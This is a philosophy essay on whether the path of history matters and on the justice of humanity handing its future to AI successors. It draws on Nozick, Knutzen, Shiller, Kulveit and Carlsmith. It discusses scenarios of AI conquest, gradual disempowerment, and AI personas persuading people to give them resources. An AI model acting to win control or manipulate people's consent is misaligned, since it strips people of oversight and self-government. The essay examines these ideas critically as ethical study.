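The recommendation is sensible, but the case is weak evidence for the theory. Many people will object to the first plan because it is unfair for one generation to take nearly everything, which is a concern about justice between generations rather than loss. The theory also doesn't clearly favour steady improvement. Using the same amount in every period would also avoid decline, and only Masny's argument about Plateau gives him a reason to prefer the rising plan.

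Compound X also makes it hard to say when the failure happens. If the first generation uses up the compound and the orchestras close three centuries later, the people alive then may have done everything they could to keep them open.

### Losses on an additive list

An additive theorist must assign each loss a date, but the choice of date doesn't affect the total. Suppose each of the three drops in Fall involves neglect worth −2. If we subtract this in the period when the drop occurs, Fall becomes 8, 4, 2, 0, with a total of 14. Rise involves no neglect and stays at 20. An additive theorist can therefore rank Rise above Fall, as Masny does, just by adding neglect to the list of bad things.

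This suggests that his account isn't about shape. He says that it gives no significance to the pattern of value, and he counts conservation among the impersonal values. But he introduced Improvement and Decline as the same periods in a different order. If failures of conservation make periods worse, and Decline has more of these failures, the two histories don't contain equally good periods. His account would then explain why Decline is usually worse by showing that the two histories usually differ in more than the order of their periods.

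Masny could reply that losses are relational. If nobody in a period can read an old script, that period, considered by itself, may be the same whether people neglected the script or never had it. On a strict additive view, neglect can't lower the period's score, because neglect is a relation to earlier periods. On this reading, Masny's account is a rival to the strict additive view. But an additive theorist like Dorsey, who already lets other periods affect how good a period is, can accept everything Masny says about losses and still add up the values of the periods.

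To separate his account from that broader additive view, we would need a case where the badness of a loss depends on more than what people lost and how they lost it. Nebel mentions the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, which he thinks we would have reason to recover if we could. Suppose that in two histories careless librarians lose the book at the same date. Centuries later, scholars in one history find a copy in a monastery, while in the other a writer composes a new treatise that is just as good. Both histories contain the same failure and end with an equally valuable book, so they tie if the penalty for each loss is fixed. Masny's account gives no reason to rank them differently, because the neglect was equally bad in both and conserving something adds no value of its own. Anyone who thinks the first history is better because the discovery partly makes up for the loss believes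 that people can still change how much a past failure counts against their history.

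## Finishing what earlier generations began

If scholars can partly make up for the loss of a book by finding a copy, people may improve a history by completing work that earlier generations left unfinished. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, didn't believe that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, so he couldn't object to human extinction just for preventing many happy lives. Similarly, though, he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because it included unfinished long-term endeavours. He treated this as a personal preference, not an argument that ought to convince others.

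### Value in continuing and value in progressing

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, looks for reasons for Bennett's preference. He distinguishes two kinds of value that a shared activity can have. It has perpetuation-value if it is good for people to continue it, and progress-value if it is good for them to complete it or get closer to doing so. Only an activity with a goal can have progress-value. The goal of science is to understand nature systematically, even if nobody knows how much of nature human minds can grasp. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, citing Picasso's reported remark on visiting the Lascaux cave, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." On this assumption, art can have perpetuation-value but not progress-value.

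Many explanations of why extinction would be bad rely on perpetuation-value. There could always be more happy lives, and people could go on conserving the same culture forever. Knutzen wants an explanation on which it matters that people make progress. By this he means that they should go further with the important projects they have already begun, not that more achievements are always better.

The goal must also be worth reaching, since starting a climb doesn't by itself give a climber a reason to finish it. Knutzen thinks moral goals, such as ending hunger, can't explain why humanity should continue, because extinction would end hunger too. Feeding people may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere is a reason to carry on.

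He compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners will never see the finish, but if the last runner wins, the whole team wins. This gives Kant's builders a share in an achievement, which their heirs' gratitude could not. It also partly answers the worry that a history has no subject, because a runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has interests of its own. Knutzen puts little weight on personal shares, though, because he thinks it would be narcissistic to care about humanity's future discoveries mainly for one's own tiny contribution.

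He thinks collective meaning is at stake, which isn't the same as well-being or the number of meaningful lives. He imagines that a million years from now, culture reaches a point where no significant development is possible. People still have friends, make art and contemplate the quantum world, so their individual lives may be full of meaning, but humanity as a whole no longer makes progress. He also thinks that finding a unified theory of the physical forces would be meaningful even if scientific progress made nobody better off.

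Collective meaning therefore needn't follow the curve of well-being. Fall could contain more of it than Rise if people in Fall worked out the laws of physics while their harvests failed. Collective meaning depends on how one period's work builds on another's, so Knutzen's view is relational and not a version of the pattern account.

Knutzen raises an objection to his own view. Suppose people pass lights from hand to hand in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody will ever see it and the participants get nothing out of it. This would be pointless, and a long history of discoveries that benefit nobody might seem equally pointless. He answers that scientists, unlike the people passing lights, aim at something of genuine value, and that people can take part in science and care about it. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the value of understanding nature, which might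 be just as great if one generation had worked everything out from scratch.

To see whether finishing adds anything, suppose that two research programmes would each take one more generation, cost the same and produce equally valuable knowledge. Earlier scientists spent three centuries on the first. Nobody has started the second, but it would take no longer because it is easier. If only the knowledge matters, we have no reason to prefer either. Anyone who would choose the first because of those three centuries thinks finishing is valuable in itself, much as Velleman thought that past effort gives an unhappily married person some reason to save the marriage. Knutzen's emphasis on projects already under way suggests that he would choose the first programme. That choice would be consistent with what he says about the climber, since a goal might have to be worthwhile before finishing adds anything.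 But he gives no separate argument that the three centuries make a difference.

### Fifty years or five thousand

Knutzen calls his view historical and contrasts it with the view that extinction is bad because it would prevent a vast amount of well-being. On that view, a single generation would be better than a trillion generations if it contained more well-being, so it doesn't matter in itself whether good lives are spread across time or space. On his own view, people have a reason to finish a project with a goal only once they have taken it on. If humanity had never taken on such a project, or had completed them all, this reason for regretting its extinction wouldn't exist. He admits that this looks implausible, but replies that extinction can be bad for several reasons and he is describing only one.

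The value of progress is also bounded, since a completed science can add no more of it, whereas well-being can increase without limit. This makes the view more modest, but it also makes the value of progress easy to outweigh. Suppose completing science is worth 100 points, and partial progress earns a share of that. One future lasts 1,000 generations, each with 5 points of well-being, but gets only a tenth of the way. Another lasts 400 generations at the same level and completes science. The first is worth 5,000 + 10 points and the second 2,000 + 100. Knutzen thinks people could reasonably prefer a shorter future in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. To prefer it here, they would have to value completion far more highly or deny that extra generations add so much. Bennett could easily deny that, but someone who adds up well-being could not.

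In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) grants that collective meaning may exist and asks what would follow if it worked like meaning in a person's life. He uses the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, on which people's lives are meaningful when they actively engage in worthwhile projects they care about. These projects include creating art, improving other people's lives, and adding to knowledge.

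If so, Masny argues, many meaning-based reasons to continue have no end point. Builders began the Sagrada Família in Barcelona more than 140 years ago and will one day finish it, but that will not complete the project of making art. Nor does outlawing slavery complete the project of ending it, because people still have to enforce the ban.

Masny also argues that humanity need not have begun a project to have a reason to pursue it. On Wolf's account, someone who drifts through life without caring about anything has a reason to find something worthwhile to do. By analogy, if humanity had never attempted science or art, it would have a reason to begin, and so a reason to survive long enough to do so.

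This is plausible, but a reason to start something is different from a reason to finish it. A woman who has never written a line may have a reason to write a novel, but she has no unfinished novel to complete. Masny shows that collective meaning could give people a reason to start, but not that it couldn't also give them a reason to finish, which is the kind that depends on history. The analogy with individual meaning is also weakest here, because an empty life is bad for the person living it, whereas nobody has that relation to humanity's history. Masny acknowledges that his conclusions don't follow if collective meaning differs from individual meaning, but then Knutzen needs new arguments to explain the difference.

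Masny's last argument is that time and space matter to collective meaning in the same way. He imagines one future in which billions of devoted people work together to complete science in five decades, and another in which just as many equally devoted people do it over five thousand years, with fewer of them working at any one time. He thinks the two futures are equally meaningful. In practice, a longer future would probably contain more meaning, but only because science takes time. He allows that many small steps might be better than one giant leap, but points out that someone who adds up well-being could also prefer an even spread. He concludes that both views are about what extinction would prevent.

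He seems to be right that duration doesn't matter in itself. If scientists worked out everything in fifty years, it would be strange to wish they had taken longer just to make the story more historical. But order still matters in both futures. Somebody has to develop the mathematics before others can use it to describe the motion of the planets, and scientists build on earlier results whether those results are a month or a thousand years old. The comparison therefore counts against the idea that history must be long, but not against the idea that its value depends on how events bear on one another.

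### Whether we owe it to the dead

Knutzen sets aside the idea that people should finish the work for the sake of those who began it. Kaczmarek and Beard defend such a duty in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* They consider someone who makes a great sacrifice that duty doesn't require, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. On their account, the other person wrongs her by failing to promote that good. In their example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger who has fallen ill through no fault of his own. The operation shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Michael seems to have a complaint against Jeff, and by analogy, past people who made sacrifices for the future would have a complaint against a generation that let humanity die out.

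Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that people can benefit from being brought into existence. As Kaczmarek and Beard report, she also denies that wasting a benefit betrays anyone's trust unless the two parties had a prior agreement. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will set up a college fund for their children, Finneron-Burns thinks the neighbours don't betray the giver by spending it on a new kitchen.

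Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. They use "trust" to mean expecting people to respond to moral reasons, which doesn't require an agreement. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, rather than simply worthwhile or not. Whether the beneficiary has an obligation depends on how much difference she can make, how much she would have to give up and how willing people are to make such sacrifices anyway. Nobody has to give up more than the original benefactor did.

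On the second criticism, they say that a good life can be good for someone even if it isn't better for her than never existing. They point out that we are grateful to the people who averted nuclear war in the 1960s and 1980s, although many of us would never have been born if it had happened. On their account, we have reason to create happy people because the sacrifices of the dead would otherwise achieve less, not because of the interests of the people who would be born.

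This is a good reply to the charge that they assume what they want to prove, but their answer about the kitchen is less convincing. People who give money away without conditions usually accept that others may use it less well than they might have. Jeff's behaviour seems wrong partly because Michael gave up so much and Jeff wasted nearly all of it.

The account also covers only voluntary sacrifices. If slaves drained the marshes in Rise, they gave nothing away, so later people would not wrong them, on this account, by letting the fields flood again. Yet they suffered more for other people's benefit than any volunteer did. Many scientists, by contrast, loved their work and sacrificed little. Even if we have a duty to the dead, it may therefore be a duty to finish different projects from the ones Knutzen has in mind.

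### Progress without a destination

Knutzen rejects several assumptions of older theories of progress, such as that history passes through fixed stages, that improvement is guaranteed and that Europe leads the way, but his theory still needs goals. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi does without them in *Progress and Regression*. She describes progress as a process in which a society learns from its crises and becomes better at dealing with them, and regression as a condition that blocks such learning. On her account, whether a change is progressive depends on how it comes about, and we recognise progress by the absence of regression, not by comparing a society with an ideal. Jaeggi hopes this approach will let her criticise Western societies without treating all others as lagging behind them.

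Hanno Sauer, another philosopher who writes about moral progress, objected in 2025 that learning isn't sufficient for progress, since the Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference also used experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. He argued that learning isn't necessary either. Legalising gay marriage opened an existing institution to more people without making anyone better at solving problems, and a fall in infant mortality from 40 per cent to almost zero is progress because the children live. Sauer adds that Jaeggi's account still ranks societies, since some will have learned less than others. He considers the ranking itself harmless, because judging a practice to be worse doesn't give anyone the right to invade the people who follow it.

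Jaeggi could reply that a state planning genocide has regressed because it has lost the ability to reflect on itself. But its officials were reflecting carefully on logistics. To explain why that kind of reflection doesn't count, she would have to say that murder is wrong, which is a judgment about what a society does rather than how it learns. Sauer is right that an account of progress can't avoid such judgments.

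However, Sauer also says that a change for the better is still an improvement if it is forced. He compares it to giving up crystal meth, which is better than taking it even if somebody has to lock the user up. That is true, but it doesn't show that being forced to stop is as good as stopping because one understands what the drug does. Suppose one country abolishes slavery after campaigners persuade its citizens, and another abolishes it because an occupying army insists. Both changes are progress by Sauer's standard, but someone can accept that and still think, with Jaeggi, that the first country achieved something the second did not. To test whether this achievement matters in itself, we would have to suppose that neither country will ever bring slavery back. Otherwise, the first may seem better only because its reform is more likely to last.

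### When an AI completes the work

According to Knutzen, judging that further progress in science would be meaningful means judging that it would be meaningful for some future human beings to continue the work. They could be any human beings and needn't represent everybody, but he doesn't discuss what happens if whoever continues the work isn't human. Mathematicians have faced that question since AI systems began settling famous open problems in 2026.

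The best-known example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows its expected pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed it the next day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those results no longer depend on an assumption, so the earlier work turned out to be worthwhile regardless of who completed the proof.

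It is less clear that humanity has won the race. Runners don't win a relay if a passing car carries the baton over the line. Claude is not much like that car, though, because Alpöge guided it for months, and its argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees that AI systems can't be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. But the mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said of an earlier result by an OpenAI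 model that the model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that no human should get credit for the solution itself. If he is right, and the same applies to later proofs, humanity's success will look less like the politician's election and more like his lottery win.

But credit may matter less than understanding. Knutzen says the goal of science is to comprehend nature, not to own a list of true statements. By a similar standard, mathematicians haven't finished with the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs should be intelligible, so that mathematicians can share the ideas and check the reasoning without trusting anyone else. "Empty" is too strong, because mathematicians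 now know that the hypothesis is true and can rely on it. But people still have work to do to understand the proof, and they may well succeed. Experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his colleagues to care less about proving things first and more about digesting the proofs.

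If AI systems completed all of science in five decades, Masny's comparison would not apply, because he supposes that billions of people are deeply engaged in the work. On Wolf's account, people who merely watched would gain little meaning from the result, though they could gain some by working to understand it. On Knutzen's view, once people understood it, science would be finished, and humanity would have one less reason to continue.

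## Consent and legitimacy when humanity hands over to successors

Even if humanity had few reasons left to continue, somebody would have to decide that it should give way to other minds, and not everybody would agree. Nozick's theory counts a transfer as just only if the people who give something up were entitled to it and gave it up voluntarily. This test is hard to apply to a whole species, because it isn't clear what the species holds or who could give it away.

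### What there is to hand over

People own land, machines and savings, and on Nozick's theory they may leave all of it to an AI, if an AI can own property. They also hold public offices, but a judge doesn't own her court and can't leave it to anyone. Nobody yet owns most of the universe. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that distant galaxies aren't "ours" in any meaningful sense, although some futurists call them humanity's cosmic endowment. He thinks that if successors reached them first without harming anybody, this would be more like winning a race to settle uninhabited land than like invading a country.

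Nozick's proviso would let successors take everything unclaimed, as long as they paid people enough to live better than they otherwise would. People would have no complaint under the proviso even if they no longer decided anything important, because it protects their standard of living, not their influence.

### Dissenters

People can waive their own rights. A boxer agrees to let his opponent hit him, but his agreement doesn't allow anyone to hit his sister. On Nozick's theory, a majority has no more authority over dissenters than the boxer has over his sister. If 90 per cent of 8 billion people voted for a handover, they could give away their own rights and property, but not those of the other 800 million. A company could give away only its own assets. A government could do little more, since Nozick thinks all its legitimate powers come from rights that individuals had first.

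The framework in the last part of Nozick's book suggests how this might work. People may found whatever communities they like, as long as others are free to stay out. Nozick distinguishes utopians who want their ideal only for those it attracts, missionaries who hope to persuade everybody, and imperialists who would use force. People who want artificial heirs could belong to any of these groups, and the framework would exclude only the imperialists.

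But control over the future is harder to divide than land. If successors commanded the armies, the 800 million dissenters would keep their farms only as long as the successors respected their title. Someone with more faith in democracy than Nozick might say that a majority may decide questions that people can't decide separately, such as whether to go to war. Majority rule is easier to accept, though, when the losing side can win a later vote, which a permanent handover would prevent.

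Nozick's defence of the state gives dissenters less protection than his talk of rights suggests. He imagines people hiring private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates. That agency may then stop people who haven't joined it from enforcing their rights by unreliable methods, even without their consent, provided it compensates them for the disadvantage, for example with free protection. Suppose the dominant agency is a network of AI systems that judge cases far more accurately than human courts. It could close the courts as too unreliable and offer everyone better protection at no charge. By Nozick's standard this might be legitimate, although the dissenters would have lost their self-government without agreeing to it. Either his standard is wrong, or adequate compensation would have to include a say in how the agency governs.

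### Successors who would live better

Defenders of replacement usually begin with how good the successors would be. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), assumes that people will one day be able to build minds with any morally relevant human trait, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, but without cruelty or old age. He relies on the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more as a result, even if our choice affects who will exist. He sees no good way to accept this principle but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when that requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He argues that land and energy would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures, and concludes that we should engineer our own extinction once such creatures are possible.

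This is close to what Nozick calls a patterned principle, because it gives resources to whoever can live best on them, no matter who held them before. Nozick attacked utilitarianism with the example of a "utility monster", which gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it. Shiller's condition about costs protects people now alive, but the successors' claim on the planet still rests on how much good they would get out of it.

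Shiller says his thesis doesn't justify forcing the change on people now alive, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children. He also leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by refusing. The human population could dwindle over many generations, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company.

These limits make extinction unlikely. Suppose 99 per cent of people decide to have no children, while the other 80 million have three per couple, and their descendants do the same. Each generation is then 1.5 times as large as the last, and the twelfth has more than 10 billion people. When people are free to refuse, humanity will die out only if almost nobody refuses. Shiller suggests that a token number of humans could remain in small communities for the sake of diversity, but somebody would have to stop those communities from growing.

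Others rely on a comparison with children. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says that parents guide and teach their children but let them grow into their own beings, and that AI will be no different. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". The writer Daniel Faggella instead emphasizes the successor's rank, imagining a being as far above man "as man is above rodents".

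Even if AI systems are like children, this doesn't entitle them to everything. A couple with a brilliant son can leave him their own house but not the neighbours'. Parents also don't normally have to die out for their children to flourish. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems to corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe. He also warns against inferring that because we should care about an AI's welfare, we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. Similarly, even if Faggella's ranking shows that the successor's interests matter more than ours, that doesn't by itself give the successor a right to what we hold.

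In a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog makes the related argument that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than retaining human control. Such AIs might well decide better than governments do, and if the argument is sound, people have a good reason to hand decisions over to them. But the AIs would still need people's consent, just as a lodger who is good with money may not manage his landlady's savings unless she asks him to.

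### People not yet born

Kulveit objects that people now alive have no moral right to decide on extinction for "all future potential humans". If this means that potential people have a veto, the objection applies equally to refusing to hand over, since that would prevent countless potential successors from existing without their consent.

The objection is stronger when it concerns people who will be born. Suppose each generation is half as large as the one before. After today's 8 billion people come 4 billion, then 2 billion, then 1 billion, so roughly another 8 billion are born before humanity ends. They may owe their existence to the original decision, but they had no part in it, and they would grow up in a society that had already decided humanity would end. A slow decline could meet their complaint if each generation were really free to reverse it. But the tenth generation after ours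 would have about 8 million people, and to reverse the decline they would have to take back the planet from successors who had been running most of it for centuries.

Kulveit doesn't rule out a handover forever. He thinks people could become much wiser, both individually and together. If a much wiser humanity chose to give way after reflection, he would regard that very differently from a handover that competition brought about. Christiano also wants to wait. He would call an AI a good successor if giving it control were better than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the second kind of AI is worth 100, a good successor is worth more than 90. Even if a good successor were available, he would rather build the AI that tries to do what people want, because people could then think for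 longer before doing anything irreversible. His test depends on what the successors would do with the universe, not on who agreed to them, but waiting would give more people a chance to agree.

### Persuasion, fraud and repair

According to Kulveit, most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity are force and trickery. But the successors might change what most people want. Kulveit reports that some ChatGPT personas already persuade people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Courts look closely at a will if the main beneficiary helped write it. A vote for replacement would deserve the same scrutiny if the voters had spent years talking to the systems that stood to gain, even if those systems had never lied.

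Kulveit also lists the belief that replacement is inevitable among the ideas that make it attractive. That belief weakens any consent it produces, because people who agree only because they think refusing is pointless have given up rather than chosen. Most of his essay explains why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true, for example because they let people who build AI see themselves as heroes. This is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but Kulveit doesn't present it as a refutation.

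If successors took over by fraud, the injustice would be hard to rectify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presumes that only current victims of an injustice can claim rectification, and only from those who currently benefit. On that view, surviving humans would have a claim, but it would end when the last of them died. The philosopher Ralf Bader thinks people should treat unjust political institutions like unjust holdings and turn them into whatever would have arisen justly. This has a strange result if humanity would have freely handed over power a century later, because after that date the estimate of what would have happened might leave the usurpers in charge.

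Rectification could also favour the successors. If some AI systems have rights, and companies own them and sell their work, the profits would come from forced labour. Carlsmith says that tolerance doesn't extend to people who demand to own sentient, suffering slaves, and he is open to respecting sophisticated AIs even if they aren't sentient. Paying such systems what they would have earned might transfer a large part of the economy to them, even though no human had agreed to a handover.

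### When every step seems reasonable

Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people and steal their property from the fear, often merged with it, that AIs with different values will come to control the future. To isolate the second, he imagines a growing community of humans who love making paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding and unusually productive, and everyone else is richer because of them. Through informed and mutually beneficial exchanges, they become more powerful than all other groups combined. Other people keep large, secure "backyards", but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

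This is the Wilt Chamberlain case on a cosmic scale. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste, but not the kind of wrong a conqueror commits, and he doesn't think it would justify the same violence in response. He stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will behave so well. Barnett is more optimistic in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, instead of overthrowing governments. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that people expect little good from such AIs partly because they picture a machine that wants only paperclips.

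Carlsmith's other groups keep their backyards and their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a less comfortable outcome. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Firms that refuse to use AI lose business to those that use it, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens. People may end up with almost no influence over what happens to them, even if nobody plans a takeover.

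Humanity can hand over most of its work in small steps. Suppose 60 per cent of all income comes from human work. If firms give AI a twentieth of the remaining human work each year, and this share of income falls at the same rate, it will be 57 per cent after one year and less than 5 per cent after fifty.

Nozick's principle implies that if the starting point and every step were just, the result is just too. Anyone who can't accept this has to find a defective step or conclude that the end state also matters.

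Paying everybody what they were owed at the start wouldn't stop the handover to AI, even though past injustice makes the starting point easy to criticize. A more promising objection applies when officials begin to let AI systems decide on permits, prison sentences or budgets. A shopkeeper may replace her staff because she owns the shop, but a minister doesn't own the authority of the office and may not give it away for good. This objection identifies a real wrong in the political part of the handover. The economic part could still go ahead without that wrong, and wealth can buy political influence even if no official gives up any authority.

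Like Chamberlain's fans, people agreed to their own purchases but never to the combined effect. The same is true of rents, wages and the decline of small towns. If this were enough to make an outcome unjust, hardly any market outcome would be just.

A defender of a historical theory could instead borrow Nozick's rule about water holes, under which nobody may acquire through a series of innocent purchases what he couldn't have taken at once. A similar rule might forbid any series of transfers that leaves people unable to reverse it. But the only reason to adopt this rule is that the series ends badly. The theory would still look historical, but its verdict would depend on a judgment about the end state.

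The end state seems to matter. Nozick tells a story in which people sell shares in themselves, one permissible sale after another, until everybody owns a piece of everybody else and they all decide together how each may live. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he meant to make unlimited democracy look unattractive by showing what people would have to do to get there. He could reply that the result would be unattractive but still just.

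Carlsmith takes a similar position. He accepts that a world could respect property and the law and still be horrifying, for example if all sentient beings gradually lost everything and died out through legal competition. He thinks that to prevent this, those who care about love, joy and beauty must have enough power to preserve them. On this view, people may compete, persuade and refuse to sell, but losing a fair competition doesn't by itself entitle them to take things back by force.

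A stronger view is that it is unjust for people to have no say over the institutions they live under, however they lost it. On this view, they could use taxes or limits on ownership to regain influence, even if nobody had wronged them. The best argument for this view concerns children born at the end of the process, who never sold anything but would live under institutions that had no need to listen to them. A purely historical theory could justify their position only by pointing to the validity of their great-grandparents' contracts.

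### Public commitments in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

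The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to a parliamentary committee on the same day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were already using AI to build their next models. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

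Both statements are about who is in control, not how control might rightly pass to someone else, so a purely historical theory couldn't support either. They also leave the problem of consent unsolved. If the leading companies agreed to raise OpenAI's proposed limits, this would show only that those companies accepted the higher limits. Control over AI systems also wouldn't by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, because every system could have an owner able to switch it off while most people had no influence over any of the owners.

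Burnham's "always" would also forbid the handover that Kulveit thinks a wiser humanity might choose. Adopting the rule would be a decision on behalf of people not yet born, as replacement would be. But later generations could repeal the rule if they disagreed with it, while no human would be left to reverse a completed replacement.

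## The same successors reached by different routes

Suppose the replacement is complete and has gone well. Artificial minds live on the Earth, enjoy long lives, treat one another fairly and keep making discoveries. No biological humans are left, and the minds will flourish like this for a billion years. At least four histories could lead to this world:

- **Enhancement:** Over some twenty generations, people choose better memories, then artificial organs, and finally uploading, which means copying the workings of their brains into computers. Each generation brings up the next. After five centuries nobody has a biological body.
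- **Handover:** Within a few years, people build minds better than their own and agree to leave them the world. They have no more children and live out their lives in comfort.
- **Conquest:** People build the same minds, which kill everyone and take the Earth.
- **Asteroid:** An asteroid kills everyone. Five centuries later, artificial minds from another star settle on the Earth and never learn that humans existed.

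The strangers in Asteroid have their own songs and science. For the end states to be equal, these must be as good as the other successors' songs and science, but they needn't be the same.

In this example, humanity now scores 5 a century and the final world scores 20 a century. The four histories differ only in the next six centuries, and all end on the same date.

| Route | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
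| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancement | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| Handover | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 115 |
| Conquest | −40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Asteroid | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The six views then give these verdicts:

| View | Enhancement | Handover | Conquest | Asteroid | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint-only | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Only the final state counts |
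| Additive | Second | First | Third | Last | Only the totals count |
| Pattern | Steady rise | Rise | Plunge, then rise | Plunge, then rise | Rises are good and falls are bad |
| Narrative | Good: each generation builds on the last | Good: people set out to make worthy heirs and succeed | Bad: people's work destroys them | Bad: people's work comes to nothing | Value depends on how events bear on one another |
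| Conservationist | Depends on what people keep | Depends on what people and their heirs keep | Bad if the conquerors destroy or neglect human culture | No failure, unless people ignored the danger | Only losses in which agents had a hand count |
| Unfinished business | Work continues, if uploads are human | Work passes to others | Others seize the work | Work stops | People should get further with what they began |

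The additive view doesn't favour the gentlest route. Handover beats Enhancement by 40 points because the successors, who live far better than people do, arrive centuries earlier. Conquest comes third only because its first century is so terrible. If that century scored −20 instead of −40, Conquest would beat Enhancement 80 to 75.

The simplest pattern account gives the same order, because its bonus depends only on where a history starts and ends, and all four histories go from 5 to 20. A pattern theorist who wants to penalize the plunges more heavily can count each lost point twice. Conquest and Asteroid both fall by 45 points, so if *b* is ½, each loses a further 22.5.

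The conservationist verdict on Asteroid is the oddest in the table. On Masny's account, an asteroid that nobody could have stopped doesn't count against a history, but people letting their languages lapse in Enhancement does. He can still call Asteroid much worse overall, because of the deaths and the empty centuries. But he accepts a similar verdict in one of his own examples. In one history, people are slightly negligent about their culture while their pleasures greatly increase by luck. He ranks it below a history in which people conserve everything carefully while their pleasures decline.

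How the unfinished-business view applies to Enhancement depends on who counts as human. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity dies out on all four routes. She thinks it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it dies out only in Asteroid. Torres, a philosopher whose survey was announced in Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which humans disappear forever and leave no successors, from phyletic extinction, in which they turn into another species. Asteroid is terminal and Enhancement is roughly phyletic. Handover and Conquest are neither, because humans leave successors without becoming them.

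### Taking away the harm, the wrongs and the doubt

Most of the horror of Conquest and Asteroid comes from the deaths of 8 billion people. Torres distinguishes the badness of going extinct, the process of dying out, from the badness of being extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what the world lacks afterwards, such as happy lives, art or science.

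In all four histories, the successors supply happy lives, art and science. All four also end without the things successors can't supply, such as human bodies. So if the badness of being extinct depends only on what the later world contains, it is the same in all four, and any difference must lie in the process of going extinct.

The cases can be changed so that everybody lives a full life and the totals match those of Handover. In Conquest, the machines now secretly make everyone infertile. In Asteroid, the asteroid now misses, but its dust has the same effect, and the strangers land soon after the last person dies.

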